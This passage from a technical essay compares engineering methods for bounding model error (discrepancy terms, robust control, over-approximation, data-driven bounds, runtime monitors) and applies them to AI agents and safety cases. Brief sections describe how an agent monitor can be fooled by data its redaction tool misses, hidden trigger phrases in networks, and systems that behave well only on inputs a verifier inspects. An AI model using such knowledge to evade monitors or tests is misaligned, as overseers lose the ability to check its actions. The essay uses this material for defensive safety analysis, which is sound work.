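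| How they treated the discrepancy | Original experiment | Voltage in steps | Voltage as in heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 39.4 | 68.1 | 59.6 |
| As a function of time | 25.7 | 109.4 | 90.4 |
| As a function of the voltage and how open the channel is | 29.3 | 76.6 | 61.3 |
| As errors that persist over time | 45.0 | 104.9 | 85.7 |

The correction term that depended on time fitted the original data best but predicted new experiments worst. Its corrections matched the times at which the model went wrong in the first experiment, and different things were happening at those times in the other experiments. The term that depended on the channel's physical state predicted much better, which supports Oliver and colleagues' advice to model an error at its source.

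Even so, ignoring the discrepancy gave the best predictions for this model. For a second model of the channel, the term based on the physical state was best. Ignoring the discrepancy gave the least realistic estimate of uncertainty, but every method understated the uncertainty in some places. Lei and colleagues knew the right answers because they used simulated data. An engineer with a real heart cell would not know which method to choose.

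They also tried a more cautious approach to the drug example, keeping all 1,079 parameter sets they found that matched the original heartbeats reasonably well instead of searching for the best one. The predictions for the drug ranged widely, and the range included the correct result. Only 70 of the sets predicted the drug's effect well, and the original data gave no way to identify them. For a safety decision, this is still better than the confident wrong answer, because the engineer can see that the drug needs another experiment.

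### Standards and margins

Engineering standards turn some of this into routine. V&V 20, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer, starts from the *comparison error* *E*, the simulated value minus the measured one. Some of *E* may come from numerical approximation, uncertain inputs or the measurement itself. If these three sources are independent, their standard uncertainties combine into the *validation uncertainty*

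*u*_val = √(*u*_num² + *u*_input² + *u*_D²),

and the error due to the model lies roughly between *E* − *u*_val and *E* + *u*_val. Suppose a simulation gives a temperature of 310 degrees, a thermometer shows 300, and the three uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2 degrees. Then *u*_val is 3, and the model is probably 7 to 13 degrees too high. A sloppy experiment makes *u*_val large, so "agreement within the uncertainty" can be a compliment to the model or a criticism of the thermometer. The standard covers only the conditions in which someone has done the experiment. It leaves everything between and beyond them to engineering judgement.

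NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, is meant to make that judgement visible. Analysts grade a simulation separately on factors such as its validation, the quality of its input data and its history of use, and report the grades to decision-makers. The grades describe how much evidence there is for the simulation but don't put a limit on its error.

NUREG-1855, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in estimates of accident risk. They correspond closely to the three mistakes in the holiday ledger. Analysts express *parameter uncertainty* as a probability distribution. For *model uncertainty*, they repeat the calculation with other reasonable assumptions. *Completeness uncertainty* concerns what the analysis leaves out. Analysts can sometimes show that a known omission is too small to matter, but they can't calculate the effect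 of omissions that nobody has thought of, like the membership scheme. For those, the regulator relies on safety margins and defence in depth.

A margin works without anyone knowing the cause of the error. If the family has 2,000 euros and sets the ledger's limit at 1,800, the remaining 200 euros will pay for any unrecorded charges up to that amount, whether they come from a fee, a currency conversion or a forgotten subscription. Someone still has to decide that 200 euros is enough. (Control engineers also calculate margins against instability, which are more precise but cover a narrower class of errors.)

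Defence in depth adds barriers that should fail for different reasons. The family could ask its bank to block the card after 2,000 euros, which would stop charges that the ledger doesn't record. But if the bank's limit resets every month, it won't stop a membership that renews a month later. Two barriers offer much less protection than they seem to if both fail because of the same omission.

Nuclear engineers used to run their simulations with extreme, unfavourable inputs, according to *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (Wu, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2018). This left a considerable safety margin, but it made the simulations inaccurate and nuclear power more expensive. In the 1980s, the US regulator began to accept realistic calculations as long as engineers also quantified the uncertainty. An underestimated discrepancy is more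 dangerous under this approach because there is less margin to absorb it. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a method that does not apply a discrepancy learned in one set of experiments to other conditions.

### Applying this to AI systems

An AI developer using these methods would first have to choose a quantity to compare. In the debate safety case, developers could test human judges on mathematics questions with known answers. But the judges' error rate on research questions is an unobserved quantity in Oliver and colleagues' sense, so a discrepancy fitted to the mathematics questions doesn't apply to it.

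Modelling an error in the part of the system that causes it might help. When Kenton and colleagues trained AI systems to debate, the judge favoured long critiques. Developers could measure that bias on mathematics questions, add it to their model of the judge, and work out its effect on debates about research. But their theory of the rest of the debate would need to be as dependable as Newton's law is for the system containing the damper. The theorem about debate assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, and the evidence for that is poor.

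The method suits the holiday ledger much better, because the theory around the doubtful part is addition. If the programmers know how much each provider overcharges per payment, they can add up the total for a trip that nobody has taken yet. The form of the error can still be unclear from the data. If every payment so far was for the same amount, the programmers can't tell from the receipts whether the overcharge is a flat fee or a percentage. They can find out by asking the provider or by making one small payment of a different size, and engineers would recognise both remedies.

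Developers would also have to specify the inputs for which their estimate holds. An effort of 1.5 lies between 1 and 2, and a Gaussian process relies on the error there being similar to the errors at 1 and 2. Written instructions have no such natural order. "Pay 100 euros" and "pay 1000 euros" differ by one character, while two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. Developers can compute a distance between inputs from a network's activations, but they would need evidence that inputs close together by that measure lead to similar errors. This can fail if the network has a hidden trigger phrase, because adding the phrase to a long document barely changes the text but may completely change what the network does.

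Finally, engineers can use the same damper in the next experiment, but AI developers retrain their systems, and the debate safety case even requires them to do so throughout deployment. Sire and colleagues list the use of old parameters in a new simulation code as one case where the usual discrepancy term can't be estimated. Retraining a network raises much the same difficulty, because the recorded errors come from the previous version. Developers can repeat the measurements after each update, which is expensive if updates are frequent, or base the safety argument on parts that don't change. For example, the ledger's record of how much each provider overcharges stays valid when the family gets a new assistant, unless the new assistant books with providers that the old one never used.

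## Can one proof cover every system close to the model?

Engineers who can't say exactly how wrong a model is can often say how wrong it could be. They can then prove safety for every system within that range, and the argument becomes:

1. Every system in a certain set meets the specification.
2. The deployed system is in the set.
3. Therefore the deployed system meets the specification.

Control engineers call this an *uncertainty set*. Schuster (2023) writes in *Multivariable Robust Control* that to choose one is to "clarify what we know about what we don't know".

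### Two failures in control theory

A controller, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, measures a system and acts on it. The controlled system is *stable* if disturbances die out instead of growing. In the 1970s engineers could calculate the best controller for a given model. If they could measure the system's full internal state, the design had a guaranteed margin, and the motors could lose almost half their strength before the system became unstable. But engineers usually have to estimate the state from noisy measurements. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the best controller has no guaranteed margin in that case.

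The proof is a small example. Let *m* be the motor's real strength divided by its strength in the model. The system can be stable only if

*m* < 1 + 1/(*df*),

where *d* grows with the amount of noise the designer assumes and *f* with the weight the designer puts on accuracy. If both of these settings are 1, a motor that is 5.6 percent too strong makes the system unstable. If both are 10,000, an excess of 0.01 percent is enough. Engineers had often raised these settings in the hope of making a design less sensitive to errors.

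*Adaptive* controllers adjust their own settings as they run, so they can handle systems whose parameters nobody knows. By 1980 several had stability proofs that covered an infinite set of systems. But the proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's *relative degree*, roughly the number of lags between an action and its effect. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues simulated a system with an extra response that the model left out, about fifteen times faster than the main one.

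In one test, the controller was set to hold the output at 2 against a regular disturbance of size 0.5. The output seemed to settle, but the controller couldn't remove the disturbance and kept adjusting itself in response to the remaining error. One of its settings drifted for several hundred seconds until the system became unstable. The proofs allowed for any parameter values but not for an unknown extra lag, and every physical system has fast responses that its model omits.

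In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström blamed the drift on uninformative data. A constant target lets a controller determine only one parameter, and this controller was adjusting two. Varying the target slowly and far enough would prevent the drift, and engineers could also switch adaptation off when the data are poor. Rohrs and colleagues agree that richer signals can help but warn that the controller may still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later solved the problem for linear systems whose internal state engineers can measure.

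### The small-gain condition

Robust control, which took shape in the early 1980s, limits the size of the model's error and leaves its form open. Consider a robot arm that has to follow a command to move back and forth at frequency ω. Let |T(ω)| be the size of the arm's movement divided by the size of the commanded one, according to the model. Let |W(ω)| be a limit on the model's relative error at that frequency, counting errors in timing as well as size. The arm is stable for every error within these limits if

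|W(ω)T(ω)| < 1 at all frequencies.

This works because a modelling error acts like an unexpected push. The controller's reaction passes through the same badly modelled arm and produces another push, at most |WT| times as large as the last. If |WT| is 0.9, the pushes shrink to at most 0.9 of the first, then 0.81, and so on, and they add up to at most ten times the first. If |WT| is above 1, they can grow.

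If |T| is 1.25 at some frequency, |W| must be below 1/1.25 = 0.8 there, so the arm tolerates any error under 80 percent. But the designer may have modeled the arm as rigid when the real one bends and has a resonance, a frequency at which it swings far more than predicted. If the resonance is at this frequency and the error is 100 percent, |WT| is 1.25 and the proof no longer guarantees stability, even if the model is nearly perfect at all other frequencies. The real arm may still be stable, depending on the timing of its response. To restore the guarantee, the designer can make the arm respond less to commands at that frequency, so that |T| is below 1.

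Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, prove that if |WT| reaches 1 at any frequency, some system in the set is unstable, so the condition can't be relaxed for the set as a whole. The set includes systems of any complexity, as Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, so engineers can allow for a missing fast response without describing it. They only need to know an upper limit on its size and that it adds no instability of its own.

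The engineer's choice of W limits performance. Doyle and colleagues consider a motor with an unknown delay of up to 0.1 seconds. Their W exceeds 1 for movements that repeat faster than about once every 1.2 seconds, so |T| must be below 1 for those movements and the motor can't follow them fully.

The set may also contain systems the engineer knows to be impossible. In one of the book's exercises, a quantity *x* changes at a rate of *ax*, and a controller subtracts 10*x* from that rate, making it (*a* − 10)*x*. The system is stable for every *a* below 10, but a small-gain test centred on *a* = 0 proves this only for values between −10 and 10. The test allows equal errors in both directions, so it can't include −50 without also including 50, which is unstable. Centred on −100, the same test covers everything from −210 to 10.

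### Models with extra behaviours

Computer scientists use over-approximation for the same purpose. Suppose the holiday assistant's payment software has three states: *ready*, *waiting* for a provider's confirmation, and *charged twice*. The real software goes from ready to waiting when it sends a payment and back to ready when the confirmation arrives, which always happens within a minute. The model includes both steps but also allows waits of any length.

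From ready, the model can reach only ready and waiting, because no step leads to charged twice. Everything the real software does is also possible in the model, so the real software never charges twice either. The model's extra behaviour didn't prevent the proof, and the programmers didn't need to know how long confirmations take.

Now suppose the real software resends a payment if no confirmation arrives within 30 seconds, and some providers process both payments. The software can then go from waiting to charged twice, a step the model lacks. The proof is still correct about the model, but the family can pay twice. Adding behaviours the real software doesn't have to the model would not make up for the missing step.

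Programmers who aren't sure whether a payment can be sent twice should include that step in the model. The proof will then fail, even if every provider actually rejects duplicates, until the programmers confirm this with the providers or add their own check. Over-approximation also works only for claims about everything a system might do. The claim that the family *can* book a hotel may be true in the model only because of a step that doesn't exist in reality.

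### Planning for the worst probabilities

In a *Markov decision process*, the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. A *robust* version allows a set of possible values for these probabilities, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case result. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) presents this as a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities.

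The set's shape affects both the difficulty of the calculation and its result. According to *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024), the problem remains tractable for *(s,a)-rectangular* sets, in which the opponent picks the probabilities separately for every state and action. An example from Grand-Clément shows how this can weaken the guarantee. One action leads to a good state with probability *p* and to a bad state otherwise, and a second action has the two probabilities swapped. If nobody knows *p*, an agent can toss a coin to choose between the actions and reach the good state half the time, whatever *p* is. In a rectangular set, the opponent can make both actions lead to the bad state, which no single value of *p* would do, so the guaranteed chance of reaching the good state falls from 50 percent to zero.

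Researchers have proposed sets that keep some of these connections. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) discusses *r-rectangular* sets, which were meant to be less conservative. Long runs remain a problem because the opponent can usually choose the most harmful option at every step, so small errors accumulate as in Lobel and Parr's bound.

*Distributionally robust optimization* chooses the decision that does best under the worst probability distribution in a set. The planner chooses the set, which could be one of Watson and Holmes's KL balls. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) explains that researchers developed the approach partly because planning for the worst possible *outcome* was too cautious.

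Early versions often used every distribution with a given mean and variance. Suppose trips cost 1,700 euros on average, with a standard deviation of 100. If the costs follow a bell curve, about 0.13 percent of trips exceed 2,000 euros. For a limit *k* standard deviations above the mean, the worst distribution exceeds it with probability

1/(1 + *k*²),

which is 10 percent here. To guarantee a risk of at most 1 percent for every such distribution, the assistant would have to aim for an average of about 1,005 euros. With a bell curve, it could aim for 1,767.

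Kuhn and colleagues note that sets of this kind always include implausible distributions. Newer methods often use all distributions within some distance of past data, and planners can reduce that distance as they collect more data. If the distance is large enough, this again amounts to planning for the worst outcome, as *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets* (2025) points out.

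### Balls of inputs

Proofs about neural networks usually cover a set of inputs instead of a set of systems. In the robustness proofs for digit-reading networks, the set is a "ball" of images within ε of a given one. Ignoring rounding errors, such a proof is easy for a network that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The worst image in the ball lowers the correct label's lead by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 784 pixels, weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and an ε of 0.1, the lead falls by at most 0.784, so any image with a larger lead is safe. For networks with more layers, many verifiers calculate a range that is sure to contain each layer's values, but these ranges tend to get looser from layer to layer.

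The person running the verifier chooses ε. Doubling it to 0.2 doubles the lead that an image needs, so fewer images pass, and training a network to pass anyway often makes it less accurate on ordinary images. The ball may also have the wrong shape for the errors people care about. Moving a handwritten 7 two pixels to the side changes many pixels from black to white, which puts the new image far outside the ball, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

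### Agents built on language models

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies set-based proofs to AI agents that run commands and handle files. A monitor examines each action before it happens and calculates an upper limit on the probability that the action violates a security policy.

In their example, an agent prepares a file for an outside company. Document A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9, and the agent runs it through a redaction tool that fails 10 percent of the time. It then adds document B, which is sensitive with probability 0.2. If these events are independent, sensitive data from A gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk is

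0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But they may not be independent. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive, and B is sensitive only when nothing leaks from A. The risk is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 0.3 or more would allow this action under the first calculation and block it under the second.

The set contains every way of combining the three probabilities. A security engineer supplies those probabilities by testing the tools. Finding the exact worst case takes too long for large problems, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate a limit that may be too high but never too low. On command sequences from the Intercode benchmark, with a threshold of 50 percent, their method blocked every action it should have, with no false alarms, in an average of 0.2 seconds. A method that assumed independence blocked only 70 percent of those actions.

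Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the tools' and files' probabilities at random and counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk was above the threshold, so these percentages aren't leak rates. The experiment shows the method calculates the worst case well, but it doesn't test whether real tools belong to the set. The method also assumes that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail. If an attacker put the sensitive data into a form that the redaction tool never recognises, the monitor would still report a 30 percent risk, although the true risk would be at least 90 percent.

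Long runs weaken these limits too. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1 percent chance of containing sensitive data, the worst-case risk that the merged file contains sensitive data is 100 percent, because each file might be sensitive exactly when the others are not. The risk is 63 percent if the files are independent, and 1 percent if they are copies of one file. An engineer who knows how the files are related can often prove a much lower limit.

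Others learn the model from the agent's behaviour. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes AgentGuard, which learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs and uses it to check how likely the agent is to violate a policy. The survey found no study applying the usual tools of probabilistic verification to language-model agents' plans, and describes doing so as a feasible next step. A model learned from behaviour can easily lack a step, as in the payment example, because it may give probability zero to anything the agent hasn't done yet. To be an over-approximation, it would have to allow for actions that nobody has observed.

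### Is the deployed system in the set?

An uncertainty set is itself a model, and a proof about its members gives no evidence that the deployed system is one of them. Doyle and colleagues would like a model to cover everything the real system can do, but they consider this impossible and accept that engineers will always need a "leap of faith".

Still, a limit on an error is easier to defend than an exact description. A robot arm certainly doesn't move exactly as its model predicts, but it may well stay within 80 percent of the prediction at a given frequency, and an engineer can check this by shaking the arm. If the measurements leave some doubt, the engineer can widen the limit, which reduces performance but not safety.

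This seems a good answer for the arm, because its movements are close to linear. Any command to a linear system can be written as a sum of oscillations, so engineers can measure the system's response across the range of frequencies and use the results to predict its response to untested commands. A language model lacks this property, so a bound on how far it differs from its idealized model may be as hard to defend as an exact description of it.

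For an AI agent, it is often better to let the set contain every possible agent and to limit what surrounds the agent. The holiday ledger's proof, for example, holds whatever payments the assistant requests, so the programmers need evidence only about the gate and the providers. But a proof that covers every possible assistant can establish only what the gate enforces. It can show that the family's spending will stay under 2,000 euros, but not that they will get a decent hotel.

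## Can data from the deployed system bound the gap?

An engineer can shake a robot arm and measure how far it departs from its model, but only in some positions and under some loads. Data can therefore bound the gap only when combined with an assumption about the unmeasured cases, and the available methods differ mainly in that assumption.

### Measuring the mismatch

*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) compares a robot's simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator. Given a state *x* and an action *u*, each predicts where the robot will be one time step later. The paper aims to find a *simulation-gap function* γ(*x*, *u*) that is never smaller than the difference between the two predictions. An engineer can then design a controller to work wherever the robot ends up within γ of the model's prediction, much as in robust control.

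Sangeerth and Jagtap run the model and the simulator from a grid of states and actions, and train a small neural network γ to stay above every difference they find. To cover the points between the samples, they assume that the difference can't change too fast. If every state is within ε*ₓ* of a sampled one and every action within ε*ᵤ*, then everywhere

|simulator − model| ≤ γ(*x*, *u*) + *L*_γ√(ε*ₓ*² + ε*ᵤ*²) + *L*ₓε*ₓ* + *L*ᵤε*ᵤ*,

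where *L*_γ limits how steeply the network can change, and *L*ₓ and *L*ᵤ limit how steeply the mismatch can.

In one case study, a wheeled robot must reach a target on a floor of 3 by 3 units without hitting obstacles. In the simulator, a controller based on the model alone hits an obstacle, while one that allows for the gap reaches the target safely. But the proved margin for one coordinate is about 0.31 per step, slightly more than the 0.3 that the robot can move in that direction in one step. The network's values contribute up to 0.11, and the terms for unsampled points add about 0.2. Most of the margin comes from the steepness that the network was allowed, not from any mismatch in the data.

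The assumption about steepness is also hard to check, because *L*ₓ and *L*ᵤ are estimates from a finite set of samples. A slippery strip between two samples would be missing from both the grid and these estimates. A finer grid helps, but with two coordinates for position and two for speed, halving the spacing takes 16 times as many samples.

Real robots don't do the same thing twice, so Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, allow for a simulator with random noise. They repeat each simulated step 1,000 times and compare the average with the model. By Chebyshev's inequality, an average of *N* repeats is off by more than δ with probability at most *M*/(δ²*N*), where *M* is an upper bound on the variance. Their theorem uses two such terms for each coordinate, one for errors at the sampled states and one for errors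 between them. For a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the terms for all three coordinates add up to 4.05 percent, so the confidence is 95.95 percent. For a pendulum, it is 93.8 percent. In simulated TurtleBot runs, a controller from earlier work that ignored noise collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new controller had no collisions.

The 95.95 percent figure calls for some caution. With the variances, tolerances and 1,000 repeats listed for the TurtleBot, the theorem's formula gives only about 57 percent, so at least one of the listed values must be wrong. The proof also limits the chance of a bad average separately for each sampled state and action, but the conclusion requires that none of the averages be bad. If each of 1,000 averages had a 0.3 percent chance of being bad, we would expect about three bad averages.

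Even if the theorem held with full confidence, it would cover only the robot's *average* path. That path can run safely between two pillars while half the runs hit the left pillar and half hit the right. The 1,000 clean runs are better evidence than the theorem about whether individual runs are safe.

Both papers use a simulator as "reality", Gazebo for the wheeled robots and PyBullet for the pendulums. The bounds therefore don't cover any difference between the simulator and the physical world. The same method could in principle use a real robot, but someone would have to place it in every sampled state, including those right next to obstacles. The number of samples would also be a problem. At the stated spacing, covering the TurtleBot's states takes at least 4.9 million samples, and trying 441 actions 1,000 times each in every state brings this to over two trillion steps. Since data collection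 took only 8.7 hours, the actual sampling was presumably much sparser, perhaps because a step hardly depends on the robot's position on the floor.

### Testing a new policy on the old one's data

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, test a new policy without measuring the mismatch. They assume that a *baseline* policy already runs safely in the real setting, which they call production, and that developers want to replace it with a *candidate* trained in a simulator. Their method, Dejavu, tests the candidate on data that the baseline collects, so the candidate doesn't act in production until it has passed.

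This is possible because of importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton used to estimate the probability of rare outputs. Suppose the family's current assistant books through provider A 90 percent of the time and through provider B 10 percent of the time, while a new assistant would use each for half its bookings. A overcharges on 1 percent of bookings and B on 5 percent, though nobody knows these rates. The current assistant's records show overcharging on 1.4 percent of bookings. To predict the new assistant's rate, the programmers weight each booking by the new assistant's probability of choosing that provider, divided by the current assistant's. The weight is 0.5/0.9 for A and 0.5/0.1 for B, so on average they get

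0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5/0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5/0.1 = 0.03.

This is exactly the new assistant's rate. The programmers didn't need a model of how providers charge, and the data include any fee that appears in the records. A membership that renews a month later counts only if somebody records it as a cost of that booking. The data also contain no information about providers that the current assistant never uses.

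When a run has several actions, their weights multiply. Ten actions with a weight of 5 each have a combined weight of nearly 10 million, so one run could dominate the average. Dejavu therefore caps the combined weight. The cap can make the estimated harm too low, so the guarantee assumes that no run reaches it. Developers can partly check this, because the average weight should be 1 and drops below 1 when the cap reduces any weights. Training the candidate to stay close to the baseline keeps the weights small, but it limits each update to a small change in behaviour.

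Developers would like to watch the data come in and stop as soon as the candidate passes. An ordinary 95 percent confidence bound doesn't permit this, because someone who checks it often enough will eventually find it wrong by luck. Dejavu uses an *anytime-valid* bound, which holds at every sample size at once. In effect, a gambler starts with 1 euro and bets on each run that the cost will be low, at odds that would be fair if the average cost were exactly at the limit. The candidate passes if the gambler reaches 20 euros. If the candidate's average cost is at or above the limit, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5 percent, for the same reason as with the share price in Bengio and colleagues' guardrail.

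Suppose the limit is a 5 percent failure rate and all the weights are 1. A gambler who risks everything on each run has 20 euros after 59 clean runs, but goes bankrupt at the first failure. Dejavu limits each bet to at most half the money, so reaching 20 euros takes at least 116 clean runs, and each failure can add up to 27 more.

A system that keeps learning needs many such tests, and their chances of error add up. Dejavu divides a total error allowance α into shares of a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, one for each successive baseline. When a candidate passes, the share used for its test carries over to later tests. This is valid because the candidate was either safe, in which case the test made no dangerous mistake, or unsafe, in which case the guarantee has already failed. The probability that any deployed policy ever exceeds the limit is at most α plus the probability that the first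 baseline was unsafe. In the experiments, this bound was 7.5 + 2.5 = 10 percent.

The guarantee holds however bad the simulator is. A bad simulator tends to produce candidates with costs near or above the limit, and these need more data or never pass.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot steering around hazards, and an agent crossing a frozen lake, with 20 repetitions of each. "Production" was again a simulation, and they deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. Dejavu met its guarantee on all three tasks and got more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. One of these, an older test of the same kind, hardly improved on its starting policy. A method that learned directly in production got the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the safety limit. Dejavu could use up to 10 million production steps for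 each robot and 1 million for the lake.

The main weakness is the amount of data needed. "Safe" here means that the average cost is below a limit, so for a rare disaster, the limit has to be tiny. If the limit is one in a million, a lower bound that Tangri and Calliess prove implies that a single test at 95 percent confidence needs at least 6 million runs on average, even if the candidate never fails. They also assume that runs are independent and that the world doesn't change, so older data becomes misleading if, for example, a provider introduces a fee.

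### How much can clean runs show?

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides a robot's controller into two networks. A large one interprets the task and sends a short summary to a small one, which chooses the action using that summary and a few distance measurements. The small network has only two layers of 32 units, so Corsi and colleagues could verify it for every possible summary. For the version on a physical robot, they certified 77.1 percent of the small network's possible inputs. On the remaining inputs, a *shield* replaces any unsafe action.

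The robot never collided in 18 indoor runs with the shield, but it collided in five of 18 without it. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the runs without it only about 2 percent of the time, so the shield probably helped.

The runs provide much less evidence about how rare collisions are. If each run has a probability *p* of a collision, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 18 runs, this chance is 5 percent when *p* is 15.3 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the experiment excludes only collision rates above about 15 percent. In general, ruling out a rate of *p* takes about 3/*p* collision-free runs. A rate of 1 percent takes 299 runs, and a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million, or about 4.7 million if one of the runs has a collision.

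Verifying the small network adds evidence that counting can't provide. But the method allows up to 0.5 percent of the certified inputs to be unsafe, and it weights all possible inputs equally, however often the robot meets them. If the robot met some inputs 100 times as often as equal weighting assumes, the bound on its violation rate would be about 39 percent. The certificate also depends on the distance sensors being properly calibrated.

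Butler and Finelli (1993) made the classic case against relying on failure counts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aircraft software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this at 95 percent confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years, and 10,000 copies running side by side would still need 34 years. Having several teams write separate versions that vote on each decision doesn't avoid the problem. The combined failure rate is very low only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that takes as much testing as confirming the original claim.

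AI developers can run copies of their systems more cheaply than aircraft makers can, so 3 million trial bookings might be feasible. But the trials would have to use the version the family will get, under realistic conditions, and each retraining would restart the count.

Kang and Kim show that any computable method of testing misses some unsafe programs, and a similar result holds for AI systems that keep modifying themselves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that, for any verifier that inspects a finite set of inputs at each stage, some such system will pass every inspection while violating the safety property at every stage. The proof constructs a system that behaves correctly on the inputs the verifier will inspect and wrongly on all others.

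This works only if the inputs are fixed in advance. A verifier that picked them at random after the system was finished would catch the system in the proof almost immediately. A system that misbehaves on a fraction *p* of inputs would pass *n* random tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as before, unless it can distinguish tests from real requests. The theorem also covers only verifiers that look at the system's outputs, so it doesn't apply to proofs about the program itself, like the ledger's. The theorem counts a single bad input among infinitely many as a violation, which is stricter than many safety cases need. Gumbau Mezquita grants that whether a particular system exploits the gap is an empirical question.

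Part of the argument still matters in practice. A perfect score on a published set of tests is weak evidence about a system that someone has tuned to those tests. A system that changes itself and keeps running while its new version is being checked also acts without a certificate during the check. Dejavu avoids this by keeping the baseline in control until the candidate has passed.

### Runtime monitors

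Developers can also check whether the model fits while the system is running. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives a monitor for this from the model used in the safety proof. The monitor checks whether the model allows a transition from each measured state to the next. Mitsch and Platzer express this condition in the logic of the safety proof, and ModelPlex converts it into arithmetic comparisons that a computer can evaluate quickly, with a proof that the conversion is correct. As long as every transition passes, the real run is also a possible run of the model, so the safety theorem applies to it. This guarantee doesn't assume that the model will always fit, but it requires accurate measurements.

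Detecting a mismatch doesn't always prevent harm. Suppose a proof assumes that a car's brakes reduce its speed by at least 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car then stops within 40 metres, so it should be safe when it starts braking 45 metres from an obstacle. After half a second, the speed is 18 metres per second when it should be at most 17.5, so the monitor correctly reports that the brakes are weaker than assumed. By then the obstacle is 35.5 metres away and the car needs 40.5 metres to stop.

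A fallback has to be safe in the real system, starting from the state in which the monitor triggers it, and it can't depend on the assumption that has just failed. ModelPlex can therefore also check a control decision before it takes effect, including whether the system would stay safe if it deviated from the model by a limited amount until the next measurement. If the designers allow for brakes that slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, the car has to start braking 50 metres away to stop in time. The designers still have to decide how large a deviation to allow for. The holiday assistant has an easier fallback, since it can stop paying, although this could leave a family with flights and no hotel.

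Always falling back when the model fails would make a system useless in unfamiliar conditions. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Nathan Fulton and André Platzer let an AI system learn using several models, each with a proof about which actions are safe. The system discards models that its observations contradict and takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining ones. A car with one model for strong brakes and another for weak ones would keep the 50-metre distance needed for weak brakes until it had ruled them out. But the guarantee requires one of the models to be right, which is the realizability assumption again. If the observations contradict all of them, the system has no action left that is proved safe.

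### Bounds for language-model agents

An agent that follows written instructions has no equations of motion to monitor, so recent proposals attach probabilities to its assumptions. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that such an agent needs at least three separate checks. Under its contract, each check guarantees a property with some probability if an assumption holds, and that property is the next check's assumption. In their example, a care robot is told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The first check rejects the plan, before the robot observes anything, if it ignores the residents' rest hours. The second compares the surroundings with those for which the robot is certified, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. The third monitors the robot's movements and stops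 it when a resident steps into the corridor.

If each of the three guarantees holds with probability 99 percent, the robot is safe with probability at least 97 percent, however the failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues also offer a supposedly tighter bound that adds back the probability of each pair of guarantees failing together, but this bound is wrong. If the three guarantees fail only together, 1 percent of the time, the bound puts the probability of safety at 100 percent, when it is actually 99 percent. The error matters because several guarantees may depend on the same language model, which makes shared failures likely.

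When a contract's assumption fails, its guarantee no longer applies, and the robot has to restrict its plan or hand control to a person. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation. This would require measuring how far an instruction is from those the contract covers, and nobody has a suitable measure for the meaning of language. Estimating the probabilities is another open problem, since each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones.

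*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for a narrower problem. Three AI systems debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, a rule determines whether to act on the leading answer. If the rule never allows this, the question goes to a person. The rule reduces the debate to two numbers, the leading answer's probability and its lead over the runner-up. It then looks up the 128, 256 or 512 most similar past debates and calculates how often the leading answer was right. From this rate it subtracts one allowance for the differences between those debates and the current one, and another for the limited sample. The rule allows action if the result is at least 1 − α.

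The probability of acting on a wrong answer is then at most

δ + α + ε + P(A fails) + P(B fails).

δ covers unlucky samples, and ε covers whatever the two numbers leave out about the debate. A is the assumption that the allowance for differences between debates is large enough, and B is the assumption that ε is large enough. If the developers start with a limit of 15 percent and think that A and B each have a 5 percent chance of failing, the limit rises to 25 percent.

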